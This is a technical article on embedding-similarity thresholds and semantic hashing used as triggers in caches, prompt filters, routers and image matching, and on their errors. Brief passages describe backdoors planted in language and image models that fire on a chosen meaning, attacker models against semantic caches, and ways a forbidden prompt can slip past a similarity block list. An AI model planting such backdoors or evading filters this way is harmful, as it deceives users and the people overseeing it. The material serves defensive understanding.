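# Semantic hashes and embedding-similarity thresholds as triggers: construction, errors and attacks

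## What a similarity trigger is and where it is used

A similarity trigger is a rule that makes a computer system act when a new input is similar enough to a stored example. The input may be a typed question, a photograph or an instruction to a language model. To compare the input with the example, software converts each into a list of numbers or a short string of bits and measures how close the two are. Search engines use the same sort of measurement to rank pages, whereas a trigger uses it to decide whether to act. The action might be answering a customer, blocking a message or sending an uploaded picture to a moderator.

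Engineers want such rules because people seldom put the same request in the same words. For example, bank customers who want to cancel a payment on Zelle, an American service for sending money between bank accounts, might write "cancel zelle?" or "can i take back money i zelled to someone", and both need the same answer. An article on InfoQ, a news site for software developers, describes a team that built a semantic cache for such questions. A semantic cache answers a new query with the saved answer to a similar earlier one, so the operator does not pay for a language model to write the answer again. The team took 100 questions from banks' websites, wrote ten rewordings of each, and ran the resulting 1,000 queries through the cache.

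### From question to answer

A customer's question reaches the bank's cache as text. An embedding model converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that similar inputs get nearby lists. OpenAI's models text-embedding-3-small and text-embedding-3-large return 1,536 and 3,072 numbers by default. OpenAI's documentation describes the distance between two lists as a measure of how related the texts are. Microsoft's *Understand embeddings in Azure OpenAI Service* more cautiously calls the distance "correlated with semantic similarity". The cautious wording is better because two questions can be very similar and still need different answers.

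The cache then compares the new embedding with the embeddings of its reference examples, the stored items against which a trigger checks its inputs. In this case, they are earlier questions. The cache finds the nearest one and checks its similarity score against a threshold, a number the operator has set in advance. The threshold turns a degree of similarity into a yes-or-no decision (*Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, 2026). If the score is high enough, the customer gets the stored answer. If it is too low, the language model writes a new answer, and the cache stores it with the question. The reference examples therefore come from whatever people ask, which is convenient for the bank but also lets anyone who can send a question add to the store.

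### The two matching rules

The usual measure of nearness for embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. To compute it, multiply the two lists number by number, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squares:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

For example, let a = (1, 2, 2) and b = (2, 1, 2). Multiplying the numbers in matching positions gives 2, 2 and 4, which add up to 8. Each list has length √9 = 3, so the cosine is 8/(3 × 3) = 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 1 would mean that the lists point in the same direction, and 0 that their directions are unrelated. Doubling every number in b would not change the cosine, because it depends only on direction.

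Now write x for the input, r for the reference example, f for the embedding model and τ (the Greek letter tau) for the threshold. The rule for embeddings is:

fire if sim(f(x), f(r)) ≥ τ

The pair above would fire a trigger with τ at 0.85 and leave one at 0.90 silent.

Other triggers compare short codes. A function h turns each input into a string of bits, and the rule becomes:

fire if h(x) = h(r), or, more loosely, if h(x) and h(r) differ in at most d bits

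A semantic hash is a short binary code that is the same or nearly the same for texts with similar meanings. A perceptual hash does this for similar images, and must change little when an image is resized, recompressed or slightly edited. The number of bits in which two codes differ is their Hamming distance. For example, 10110010 and 10010011 differ in the third and eighth bits, so their distance is 2. PDQ, a perceptual hash published by Facebook, has 256 bits. The documentation of one PDQ program on pkg.go.dev, a Go package directory, repeats the specification's advice to treat two images as matching if their hashes differ in 31 bits or fewer. Two random codes of that length would differ in about 128 bits.

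Both rules occur in caches for language models. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, describe the cosine rule for caches that store finished answers and the equal-codes rule for caches that reuse a model's intermediate computations. The codes in the second kind often come from locality-sensitive hashing (LSH), a family of random hash functions that give near inputs the same code more often than far ones. A higher τ makes a trigger stricter, whereas a higher d makes it looser.

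### The acceptance region and its two errors

The acceptance region of a reference example is the set of all inputs that would fire the trigger by matching it, most of which nobody has ever produced. Under the cosine rule, the region is a cone around the direction of the reference example, and a threshold of 0.7 accepts every input within about 46 degrees of that direction. Under the code rule, it is every input whose code lies within d bits of the reference code. For PDQ at 31 bits, that is roughly 2^133 codes around each listed image, a tiny fraction of the 2^256 possible codes. A trigger with several reference examples usually fires when any one of them matches, so adding an example can enlarge the total region but never shrink it.

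The inputs that fire a trigger can differ from the ones the operator wants to fire it. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, compare the queries a cache accepts for a stored question with the valid ones, meaning those that the stored answer would satisfy correctly and completely. In an ideal cache the two sets are the same. An input that fires the trigger but shouldn't is a false positive, and one that should fire it but doesn't is a false negative. A false positive can occur even when the input matches the stored question exactly. If the stored answer to "what is the tallest mountain in the Alps" is the Matterhorn, a customer who types exactly that question gets a wrong answer at a cosine similarity of 1 (the tallest is Mont Blanc).

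The bank's stored answers were correct, but the system matched them to the wrong questions. A business owner who wrote "I don't want this business account anymore" received instructions for cancelling automatic payments, and someone looking for a cash machine was told how to check a loan balance. InfoQ reports "confidence" of 84.9% and 80.9% for these matches. These figures appear to be similarity scores written as percentages. If so, "confidence" is misleading, because a cosine similarity of 0.849 does not mean an 85% chance that the answer fits.

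Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and sometimes no threshold avoids both. The bank's test set includes "how do I reverse a completed wire transfer", which scores 0.91 against the Zelle question but needs a different answer. Suppose a slangy but genuine rewording of the Zelle question scores 0.80. Any threshold low enough to accept the rewording would also accept the wire transfer question. Zhang, Yao and colleagues make the general point that whenever an invalid query scores at least as high as a valid one, every threshold that accepts the valid query also accepts the invalid one.

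The bank's first test shows that an acceptance region can include many wrong matches. The team started with an empty cache, set τ to 0.7 and tried seven embedding models. With the small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the cache answered 60.8% of the queries. It answered 41.5% of all queries correctly and 19.3% incorrectly, so nearly a third of its answers were wrong. Since a "false positive rate" could refer to either error figure, readers should check whether it is a share of all queries or of the answers given. The remaining 39.2% of queries were not all false negatives, because the first query on each topic had nothing correct to match.

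With two larger models, e5-large-v2 and instructor-large, the cache answered 99.9% of the queries and got 99.0% wrong. These figures are consistent with a single stored query matching all the others. The first query would have missed, since the cache was empty, and been stored. The other 999 would then have fallen within its acceptance region. Nine of them were rewordings of the same question and got the right answer, which accounts for the 0.9% that were correct.

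A threshold of 0.7 thus means little without knowing which model it is used with. A threshold can also fail in the opposite way, by never firing. vLLM Semantic Router is software that distributes requests among language models. According to its documentation page *Embedding Signal*, cosines between images and descriptive phrases run from about 0.04 to 0.17 in the router's bundled model. The page suggests a threshold of 0.10 for these comparisons, and its usual threshold for text, 0.70, would never fire.

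### Why a cryptographic hash cannot do this work

An ordinary cache relies on exact matching, as AWS's *Overview of semantic caching* notes, so the new string must equal the stored one. Exact matching cannot confuse a wire transfer with a Zelle payment, but it fails on "How do I cancle a Zele paymet?" and would fail on the correctly spelt question with an extra space.

Programmers often carry out exact matching with a cryptographic hash, a function that reduces an input of any length to a short code and makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same one. Such a function has the avalanche effect: a change of one bit in the input flips about half the bits of the output. Computer Science Wiki gives an example with the hash function SHA-224. Adding a full stop to a sentence about a fox and a dog changes 111 of the 224 output bits. *Strict Avalanche Criterion of SHA-256 and Sub-Function-Removed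 Variants* measured the effect at scale on the core of a closely related function. The 2024 study fed in a million random inputs, flipped each of their 512 bits in turn, and found that 49.99997% of the output bits changed on average. (SHA-256 narrowly fails a stricter test, which asks the same of every single pair of input and output bits. The worst pairs stray from one half by about a quarter of a percentage point.)

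A similarity trigger cannot use a function with the avalanche effect, where a small change to the input flips about half of the output bits. The code rule fails if h is SHA-256, for example, because two spellings of the Zelle question would get codes about 128 bits apart, and so would the Zelle question and a soup recipe. No value of d would separate respellings from unrelated text.

Lacking it has a price. Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that the property which lets a cache recognise a rewording is the same property that lets unlike inputs collide, where a collision is a match between two inputs of different meaning or content. They support the argument with a lower bound. Suppose that a cache could correctly answer 40% of incoming queries and that it fires on 60%. Even if all the answerable queries hit, they fill only 40 of every 60 hits, so at least a third of the hits are wrong. In general:

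share of hits that are wrong ≥ 1 − (share of queries for which a hit would be right) / (hit rate)

This limit follows from counting alone, and it applies only when a trigger fires more often than there are correct matches to find. It gives operators a reason not to pursue a high hit rate for its own sake. It doesn't cover how easily someone can force a collision on purpose, which can only be determined by experiment.

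### Where similarity triggers are in use

The same rules also control actions other than caching. WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard*, a filter in front of a language model, compares each prompt with phrases listed by the operator. It blocks prompts near a denied phrase and, if the operator has listed allowed phrases, prompts that are near none of them. Both thresholds default to 0.65. In vLLM Semantic Router, each category has its own example phrases and threshold (0.75 for technical support and 0.72 for account management in the documentation's sample), and by default only the strongest match counts. Operators of upload services use perceptual hashes to compare pictures with lists of known illegal images.

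The least familiar use is inside a model, as the trigger for a backdoor, which is behaviour that somebody has planted in the model and that appears only when the input meets a chosen condition. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, distinguish backdoors that respond to particular tokens, the word fragments a model reads, from backdoors that respond to meaning. A backdoor of the second kind might produce a hostile answer to any prompt about a certain politician. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a similar construction for an image generator. Its trigger consists of the embeddings of many paraphrases of one scene, all with the same subject, action, object and setting. Training gives a backdoored model a region of inputs on which its behaviour changes, so it needs no code that compares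 a cosine with τ. That region can be too wide or too narrow, as a cache's can.

| Use | What fires the trigger | What happens | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic cache | A query close to a stored query | The user gets the stored answer | An answer to somebody else's question | One more paid call to the language model |
| Block list for prompts | A prompt close to a denied phrase | The filter rejects the prompt | A harmless request fails | A forbidden request gets through |
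| Allow list for prompts | A prompt close to an allowed phrase | The filter lets the prompt pass | An unwanted request gets through | A legitimate user gets a refusal |
| Query router | A request close to a category's example phrases | The request goes to that category's model | The wrong model handles the request | The request takes a default route, which may not suit private data |
| Known-image matching | An upload whose code is within d bits of a listed code | The service blocks the upload or sends it for review | An innocent person loses a picture or comes under suspicion | A known illegal image circulates |
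| Backdoor condition | A prompt close to the planted meaning | The hidden behaviour appears | It appears in ordinary use and may give the backdoor away | It fails to appear when its maker wanted it |

Allow lists and block lists use the same calculation, but they differ in what happens when the trigger doesn't fire. That outcome is safe for an allow list such as a bank's cache and dangerous for a block list such as an image filter. Whether a threshold is cautious therefore depends on its use, and a setting copied from one use to another can have the opposite of the effect the operator intended.

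### Who can exploit a trigger

Zhang, Liu and colleagues assume an outside attacker who can only send inputs, read the replies and time them. This attacker cannot see the embedding model, its vectors or the threshold, and cannot edit the cache. Timing can suggest whether an answer was stored, since stored answers tend to come back faster than new ones. Zhang, Yao and colleagues assume an outsider who also knows the matching rule and has full access to the embedding model. This second assumption is safer for a defender because many embedding models are free to download.

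The designer has a much stronger position, because whoever chooses the code, the reference examples and the threshold decides which inputs fire the trigger. The designer can make that region cover something its users never agreed to. Das and colleagues study the case in which the builder of a language model is the adversary. The builder controls all of the training and then offers the model on a public sharing platform, where adopters can see little of where it came from. In the bank example, the equivalent adversary would be a supplier who delivers the cache with its questions and answers already loaded.

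## Choosing the code: embeddings, random hashes and learned hashes

The builder of a trigger must first decide how to store the reference examples. The bank's cache could keep the full embedding of every question and compute the cosine between each one and an incoming message, which takes very little computation for a thousand questions. A million embeddings of 1,024 numbers, at 32 bits a number, fill about 4.1 gigabytes, and every incoming message then needs a million cosines. Short binary codes take less memory and are faster to compare, but they discard some information that may be needed to tell a Zelle payment from a wire transfer.

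### Codes as memory addresses

Semantic hashing dates from 2007, when Salakhutdinov and Hinton, in *Semantic Hashing*, trained a neural network to compress news stories into codes as short as 20 bits. Similar stories tended to get similar codes, and each code served as a memory address. To find stories like a given one, the program computed that story's code, flipped a few bits and read the stories stored at the resulting addresses, without searching the collection. *Self-Taught Hashing for Fast Similarity Search* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2010) gives a 4-bit toy example in which a query has the code 0000 and the program checks that address and its four neighbours, 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001.

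For a code of b bits, the number of addresses within Hamming distance d is

1 + b + b(b − 1)/2 + … + C(b, d)

where C(b, d) is the number of ways to choose d bits out of b. A 32-bit code has 1 + 32 + 496 = 529 addresses within distance 2. The count is the same whether the store holds a thousand items or a billion, but it grows quickly with distance, to 5,489 addresses at distance 3 and 41,449 at distance 4.

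*Unsupervised Multi-Index Semantic Hashing* (Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to avoid most of these lookups. The program cuts each 32-bit code into four 8-bit pieces and builds one table per piece. Two codes that differ in at most three bits must match exactly on at least one piece, because three bits can fall in at most three pieces. Four lookups, one per table, therefore find every stored code within distance 3. They also return many codes that are further away, which the program removes by comparing the full codes. With a million evenly spread codes, each lookup would return about 3,900 candidates.

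Salakhutdinov and Hinton's network takes as input the number of times each of 2,000 common words occurs in a document. A series of layers shrinks these counts to a short code, and a mirror-image series rebuilds the counts from the code. Training adjusts both halves to rebuild the counts as accurately as possible, so the code has to hold whatever best predicts the document's words. The code units output fractions, but an address must be made of bits, so Salakhutdinov and Hinton added random noise to each code unit's input during training. Noise easily blurs middling values but hardly affects extreme ones, so training pushed the values towards 0 or 1, and rounding them afterwards changed little.

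They tested 20-bit codes on 402,207 Reuters news stories. For each query, the program read all 6,196 addresses that differed from the query's code by at most 4 bits, which gave a shortlist of about 2,500 stories in half a millisecond. It then ranked the shortlist in about 10 milliseconds with TF-IDF, an older method that compares word counts and gives rare words more weight. Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) took about 500 milliseconds for the same search. Ranking only the shortlist did not reduce precision (the share of retrieved stories that are relevant) or recall (the share of relevant stories that are retrieved).

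Salakhutdinov and Hinton acknowledge that documents with similar content can get distant codes, even though documents with nearby codes have similar content. This weakness is more serious for a trigger than for a search engine. A search engine that misses a few relevant stories still returns others, but a trigger with only one matching reference example fails to fire if that example's code is distant. Raising d far enough to reach it would let in a huge number of unrelated inputs. Salakhutdinov and Hinton suggest training several hash functions on separate data and accepting a match under any of them. The same remedy is used with random hashes, where the gain is easy to calculate.

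### Random hyperplanes

A hash needs no training of its own if the embeddings are already good. Charikar (2002), in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*, builds each bit from a random vector r, whose entries come from a normal distribution. The bit for an embedding u is 1 if r · u ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. In geometric terms, r defines a hyperplane, a flat surface through the origin that cuts the space in half, and the bit records the side on which u lies. For two embeddings at an angle θ (in radians),

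P(same bit) = 1 − θ/π

The two embeddings lie in a plane through the origin, and the hyperplane cuts this plane along a line through the origin. Because the normal distribution is the same in every direction, the line is equally likely to lie at any angle from 0 to π. The two bits differ only if the line passes between the embeddings, which are separated by an angle θ, so this happens with probability θ/π.

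The formula uses the angle because no such formula exists for the cosine. Charikar proves that if random hash functions agree with a probability equal to some similarity score, then 1 minus that score must obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. 1 minus the cosine violates this inequality. For vectors in a plane at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the two short steps measure 1 − 0.71 = 0.29 each, while the direct step measures 1. This doesn't matter in practice, since each cosine corresponds to exactly one angle.

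At a cosine of 0.9, the angle is 25.8 degrees and two embeddings agree on a bit with probability 0.856. At a cosine of 0.5, the angle is 60 degrees and the probability is 0.667. A single bit barely distinguishes the two cases, so a trigger fires only if several bits all match. With 16 bits, the probability of a match is 0.856^16, or 8.4%, for the close pair and 0.667^16, or 0.15%, for the distant pair. This makes the close pair 55 times as likely to match, compared with 1.3 times for a single bit.

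Unfortunately, this trigger would also miss 92% of pairs with a cosine of 0.9. The cure is to draw further sets of 16 random vectors, build a separate table of codes from each, and fire if the codes match in any table. If p is the probability of agreeing on one bit, k the number of bits in a code and L the number of tables, then

P(match in at least one table) = 1 − (1 − p^k)^L

With 20 tables, the close pair matches about 83% of the time and the distant pair about 3%.

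| Bits per code | Tables | Match at cosine 0.9 | Match at cosine 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 29% | 3.9% |
| 8 | 20 | 99.9% | 55% |
| 16 | 1 | 8.4% | 0.15% |
| 16 | 20 | 83% | 3.0% |
| 16 | 100 | over 99.9% | 14% |
| 24 | 20 | 39% | 0.12% |
| 24 | 100 | 91% | 0.6% |

A pair must match on every bit in at least one table, so adding bits per table reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and adding tables does the opposite. Increasing both can reduce both kinds of error, as it does in the step from 20 tables of 16 bits to 100 tables of 24 bits, but that step also raises storage per item from 320 bits to 2,400.

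These percentages are probabilities over the random choice of vectors. Once the operator has drawn the vectors, a given pair either matches or it doesn't, so a customer who resends a missed question will get another miss. The formula also assumes that the inputs were chosen without knowledge of the vectors, but an adaptive attacker can gain that knowledge piece by piece.

Hashing also can't correct an embedding's errors. With 16 bits and 20 tables, the bank's wire transfer question, at a cosine of 0.91, would have an 87% chance of wrongly matching the Zelle question, while the slangy rewording, at 0.80, would have only a 40% chance of matching.

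Charikar points out that the Hamming distance between two random-bit codes also gives an estimate of the angle θ between the embeddings, since on average a fraction θ/π of the bits differ. With 256 bits, a pair at cosine 0.9 differs in about 37 bits and a pair at cosine 0.5 in about 85, with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 bits. A limit of d = 60 would separate nearly all such pairs. With 16 bits, the averages are 2.3 and 5.3, the standard deviations are 1.4 and 1.9, and no limit separates the pairs well. When the trigger counts differing bits, a longer code can reduce both kinds of error, but the program can no longer go straight to one address and has to scan the codes or cut them into pieces.

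### Learned hashes

Random hyperplanes are chosen without regard to where the data lie. If most of a bank's questions concern payments, their embeddings cluster together, so many hyperplanes will miss the cluster and give every question in it the same bit. A learned hash places its boundaries where the documents are.

Self-taught hashing (Zhang et al., 2010) links each document to its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, then looks for codes that keep the Hamming distance between linked documents small, giving closer pairs more weight. Choosing the bits directly is hard, so the method first finds real numbers with a standard eigenvector calculation, then converts them to bits by splitting at the median across documents. Each bit is therefore 1 for half of the documents. This balance prevents documents from clustering in a few codes, which would cause accidental matches in a trigger.

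That procedure gives codes only to documents already in the collection. For new documents, the method trains a separate classifier for each bit, and the classifiers can be wrong. If a code has 32 bits and each classifier is right 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, a new document would get a fully correct code only 19% of the time and would have 1.6 wrong bits on average. With such a hash, a trigger that requires equal codes would miss most of its targets, so it needs to allow a few differing bits.

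Later methods let one network do the whole job. Chaidaroon (2017), in *Variational Deep Semantic Hashing for Text Documents*, uses an encoder that turns a document's word counts into a probability distribution over short vectors s, and a decoder that predicts the document's words from a vector drawn at random from that distribution. Training maximises

E[log P(words | s)] − KL(Q(s | document) ‖ P(s))

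The first term is higher when the decoder predicts the words well. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution Q departs from a standard normal distribution P, whose entries are independent. Penalising that departure discourages bits from carrying the same information. After training, the method compares each entry of the vector with a threshold to get a code, which is typically 4 or 8 bytes long.

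Converting to bits after training causes errors that the training doesn't account for. Hansen, Hansen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Neural Generative Semantic Hashing*, therefore produce the bits during training. They also train the network to rank documents by learning which of two is closer to a third. Their codes performed about as well as the best earlier ones while using a half to a quarter as many bits. The similarity judgements used to train the ranking came from another hash, self-taught hashing, and no human checked the judgements of either.

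Hansen (2021), in *Representation Learning for Efficient and Effective Similarity Search and Recommendation*, argues that LSH is less suited to capturing meaning than learned hashes because it uses no training data. This is a fair objection when the hash works on word counts, as in the 2007 comparison with Reuters stories. It is much weaker when the input is an embedding from a trained model, because the random hyperplanes then preserve angles that already reflect meaning. He (2025), in *A Survey on Deep Text Hashing*, still lists combining learned text hashing with large language models as a direction for future research. An old result in which a learned hash beat LSH is therefore weak evidence that it would do so in a trigger built on a current embedding model.

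### What the published scores measure

A common score for a learned hash is precision among the 100 nearest, which is the share of relevant documents among the 100 whose codes are closest to a test document's code. Researchers rarely have people judge the relevance of each pair, so they use topic labels instead. Testing on 18,845 posts from 20 internet newsgroups, Salakhutdinov and Hinton counted two posts as relevant to each other if they came from the same newsgroup. They said this is not "a particularly good measure of relevance", though it is the same for every method compared.

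Precision measured by shared topic labels is a worse measure for triggers than for search. A five-bit hash could give every post in a newsgroup the same code and each newsgroup a different one. Its precision would be perfect, but it would be useless as a trigger because any post about hockey would match every other post about hockey. The bank's questions about wire transfers and Zelle payments would probably share a topic label too, so confusing them would raise the hash's score. Some methods also use the labels in training. In one version of Chaidaroon's method, the decoder must predict a document's labels as well as its words, which suits topic search but may give similar codes to questions that need different answers.

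The score also doesn't depend on the threshold. A search for the 100 nearest documents always returns 100, however far away they are, whereas a trigger often shouldn't fire at all. Choosing a code for a trigger requires pairs of inputs labelled by whether a trigger built from one should fire on the other, including pairs on the same topic where it should not.

### What compression costs now

Many builders shorten the embedding itself instead of using a separate hash function. Quantisation does this by storing each number in fewer bits. The int8 format replaces each 32-bit number with one of 256 levels, which takes a quarter of the space. One-bit quantisation records only whether each number is positive, which takes 1/32 of the space. This is Charikar's rule with the coordinate axes in place of random vectors, so the formula for random hyperplanes doesn't strictly apply.

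Recent evidence suggests that int8 codes lose little performance, but results for one-bit codes are mixed. Ponel, Polignano and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization*, tested four embedding models on 38 standard tasks. For mxbai-embed-large-v1 embeddings at their full length of 1,024 numbers, int8 codes kept 99% of the original performance on average, and one-bit codes kept 83%. One-bit codes kept 95% on pair classification, where the system decides from a cosine whether two texts are duplicates or paraphrases, but 49% on retrieval, where it picks the right document from a collection.

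A cache has to do both tasks, finding the nearest stored question and then deciding whether it is near enough. Neither percentage is the share of correct decisions at a single threshold. The retrieval figure may also overstate accuracy for a large store. The study left out the big collections because they took too long to run, and in a big collection the right document is harder to tell from the most similar wrong ones.

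However, the test was unfavourable to one-bit codes in one respect. The software packed eight bits into each byte and treated the bytes as ordinary numbers instead of computing Hamming distances. A difference in the leading bit of a byte therefore changed its value by 128, and a difference in the last bit changed it by 1, although each bit stores one sign. Some of the loss may come from this scoring, but the study can't show how much.

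Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026), in *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, kept each bit as a separate number and found a much smaller loss. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a larger model, quantisation alone, to one bit per number, caused only a small drop in their classification and retrieval tests. The two studies used different models and datasets, so the difference in loss may not be due entirely to scoring. Designers considering one-bit codes should test them with the model and comparison rule that the trigger will use.

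Builders can shorten an embedding further by keeping fewer numbers as well as using fewer bits for each. In the experiments of Kisako and colleagues, Qwen3-Embedding-8B kept about 99% of its classification score with a thousandth of the original storage. Retrieval scores fell more, with gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct keeping at best 52% of its original score at a thousandth of the storage and 96% at a hundredth. The smaller model nomic-embed-text-v1.5 kept only 66% at a hundredth and needed a tenth to reach 99%. Classification needs only enough detail to distinguish broad groups, which is another reason not to judge a trigger's code by topic labels.

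In a worked example by Ponel and colleagues, extreme compression turns a query and a relevant text into identical one-bit codes, so the distance between them is zero and all information about their order is lost. If the bank's two payment questions also became identical codes, no limit on Hamming distance could separate them. Even milder compression changes the scale of the scores, so an operator who compresses the embeddings should set the threshold again.

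Newer methods aim to produce better binary codes without training. *LLMs Meet Isolation Kernel* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports text retrieval up to 16.7 times faster than with the original embeddings, with up to 16 times less memory and comparable accuracy. These retrieval tests don't show how well the codes would separate valid matches from invalid ones at a fixed threshold.

### Speed, memory and errors

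The table compares the options for a million reference examples, starting from embeddings of 1,024 numbers. The memory figures cover only the codes.

| Code | Memory | Speed | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full embedding, 32 bits per number | 4.1 GB | One cosine per example | The embedding model itself |
| int8 embedding | 1.0 GB | Little or no gain in Ponel and colleagues' timings | Slight rounding |
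| One-bit embedding | 0.13 GB | Fast bit counting | Close neighbours may share a code |
| LSH, 20 tables of 16 bits | 0.04 GB | 20 lookups, then a check of the candidates | Chance misses and chance matches |
| Learned hash, 32 to 64 bits | 0.004 to 0.008 GB | A few lookups or a very fast scan | Poor fit to new kinds of input |

Counting bits makes search much faster. On a 2007-era 3 GHz processor, Salakhutdinov and Hinton searched a million 128-bit codes in 3.6 milliseconds, against 72 milliseconds for a million lists of 128 ordinary numbers. But 72 milliseconds is short compared with the time a language model takes to write an answer, and searching a cache with a few thousand entries takes far less. For stores of that size, the full embedding is the sensible default, and int8 is the obvious next step if memory runs short.

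With larger stores, a common design uses the hash as a pre-filter to pick out candidates, then compares their full embeddings with the input's. The exact comparison removes most of the chance matches that the hash let through, so the operator can use a loose hash with short codes and many tables. A trigger that fires on equal codes alone, as in some caches for intermediate computations, also fires on those chance matches.

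The exact comparison can't recover a reference example that the hash left out. With 16 bits and 20 tables, the filter drops about 17% of pairs at a cosine of 0.9, and lowering the final threshold τ doesn't bring them back. These losses do more harm in a block list than in a cache. Occasionally the omissions help. In the 2007 experiments, TF-IDF was more accurate on a shortlist chosen with 128-bit codes than on the whole collection, because the codes had excluded some documents that TF-IDF wrongly ranked high. An operator can find out which effect dominates by comparing a sample of real inputs with every stored embedding and examining the matches that the filter dropped.

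## Finding the inputs that match wrongly and those that are missed

A trigger that keeps full embeddings and searches them exactly still makes mistakes, most of which have one of a few causes. The table gives an example of each cause. InfoQ reports the stocks and loan pairs as errors from the bank's system. The honey pair comes from *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026), by Singh, Wang and other engineers at Apple. The other pairs are invented.

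| Error | Cause | Reference example | New input |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | Negation | "Tell me when my balance is low" | "Don't tell me when my balance is low" |
| False positive | Swapped name or number | "What is the daily limit on a debit card?" | "What is the daily limit on a credit card?" |
| False positive | Added constraint | "How do I buy stocks" | "How do I buy stocks after hours?" |
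| False positive | Same topic, different intent | "What happens if I miss a loan payment" | "Can I skip my loan payment this month" |
| False negative | Distant paraphrase | "Can my dog have honey?" | "What's the word on my dog having honey?" |
| False negative | Another language | "How do I cancel a Zelle payment?" | "Wie storniere ich eine Zelle-Zahlung?" |
| False negative | Dilution | "How do I report a stolen card?" | A 300-word account of a holiday that mentions the theft once |

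### Small edits that change the meaning

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a drift guard, a program that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if the cosine falls below 0.60. He gave it 56 rewrites that broke the original meaning, and it missed them all. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. The lowest score among the 56 was 0.83, so the alarm had no chance of going off. (In a cache, which acts on high similarity, these would all be false positives.)

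Some kinds of edit gave worse results than negation. Frias compared them using the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful rewrite scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means that every wrong rewrite outscores every faithful one. On a test set written separately from his own, the AUROC was 0.44 for negation, 0.13 for weakened obligations ("must" to "should") and 0.07 for changed quantities or units.

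The scores are low because reversing an instruction may take one word, while restating it faithfully can replace nearly all of them. In Frias's test texts, an instruction and its natural reversal shared about 72% of their combined distinct words, compared with 6% for an instruction and its full restatement. A cosine similarity that depends mostly on wording therefore ranks the reversal above the restatement. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words, the two best of nine model configurations reached AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90. So some embeddings do reflect a reversal, but ordinary rewording usually changes them more. Frias had only ten pairs for each combination of conditions and one annotator, so the exact figures may not carry over to other texts.

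Other models show the same weakness. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compared two copies of a long sentence about Fulbright grants, one with the words "very well" added. Their cosine similarity under the embedding model SONAR was 0.96, and negating one copy raised it to 0.98. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) examined models that match descriptions to sound recordings. On average, a negated description was slightly closer to its affirmative version than to its paraphrase.

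Swapped names and numbers cause the most errors when requests follow a template. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, on 10,000 synthetic prompts that shared a structure but had different items, attributes and prices, and every cache hit was wrong. Almost any reuse would be wrong on such traffic, so the result shows the risk of templated requests, not a typical error rate.

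A match can also be partly right. *KGCache* (2026) describes a cache that reuses facts fetched from a knowledge graph, a database of linked entities, when a similar question arrives. At every threshold tested on one set of complex questions, the reused facts covered only some of the entities a fresh search would have found. Still, at a threshold of 0.95, the answers' accuracy score stayed within 1.2 percentage points of the score without a cache.

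Zhang, Yao and colleagues tested more varied traffic by replaying three collections of prompts at a threshold of 0.90. Only some hits were valid: 15.8% for chatbot prompts, 14.2% for search queries and 53.3% for classification prompts. Their embedding model belongs to the e5 family, which tends to give high similarity scores (the bank's e5 model matched everything at 0.7), so a threshold of 0.90 is less strict than it sounds.

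### Valid matches that score too low

Singh and colleagues note that a cautious threshold can miss pairs as clearly interchangeable as the two honey questions. They simulated a cache that checks near misses in the background and saves the approved answers for reuse. This raised the share of search queries served with curated answers by 290%. The simulation assumed perfect checking because it used the benchmark's labels to approve matches, but the size of the gain suggests that the threshold alone had excluded many valid matches.

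A question translated into another language is a paraphrase that shares almost no words with the original. Its similarity score depends on the languages in the embedding model's training data, so the builder has to test each language that users are likely to write in.

Dilution happens because every text, whether it has three words or 300, gets an embedding of the same length. In a long message, the sentence that matters may have little influence on the embedding, so a block list could miss a forbidden request surrounded by harmless text.

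### Why no threshold fixes both errors

Suppose a bank has stored the question "Is there a fee for using my card abroad?" and three messages arrive. The cosines are invented.

| Message | Should it match? | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there a charge for using my card abroad?" | Yes | 0.95 |
| "Is there a fee for using my card at home?" | No | 0.93 |
| "what do you take off me when i pay in euros" | Yes | 0.78 |

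A threshold of 0.94 admits only the first message, so it wrongly excludes the third. A threshold of 0.75 admits all three, including the second, which should not match. A threshold of 0.85 is worse than either because it admits the second and excludes the third.

No threshold works here because the wrong message scores higher than a right one, as the ordering argument of Zhang, Yao and colleagues implies. One such pair rules out a perfect threshold, but a good one may still exist if these pairs are rare in real traffic. The argument also applies only to a fixed set of reference examples. If the bank also stored the euro question, the third message would have a closer match.

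### What the embeddings may leave out

A cleverer comparison than the cosine might put the three messages in the right order. Zhang, Yao and colleagues argue that this approach has a limit as well. Let V be whether a match is valid, X the texts involved (the stored question, the new query and the stored answer) and Z the embeddings of the two questions. Then

I(V; Z) = I(V; X) − I(V; X | Z)

The left side is the information the embeddings carry about validity, or how much they reduce uncertainty about V. The last term is the information about V that the texts would add beyond what the embeddings provide. If it is above zero, the embeddings carry less information about validity than the texts do. No comparison that uses only the embeddings can recover the missing information, because a calculation on Z cannot add information that Z lacks.

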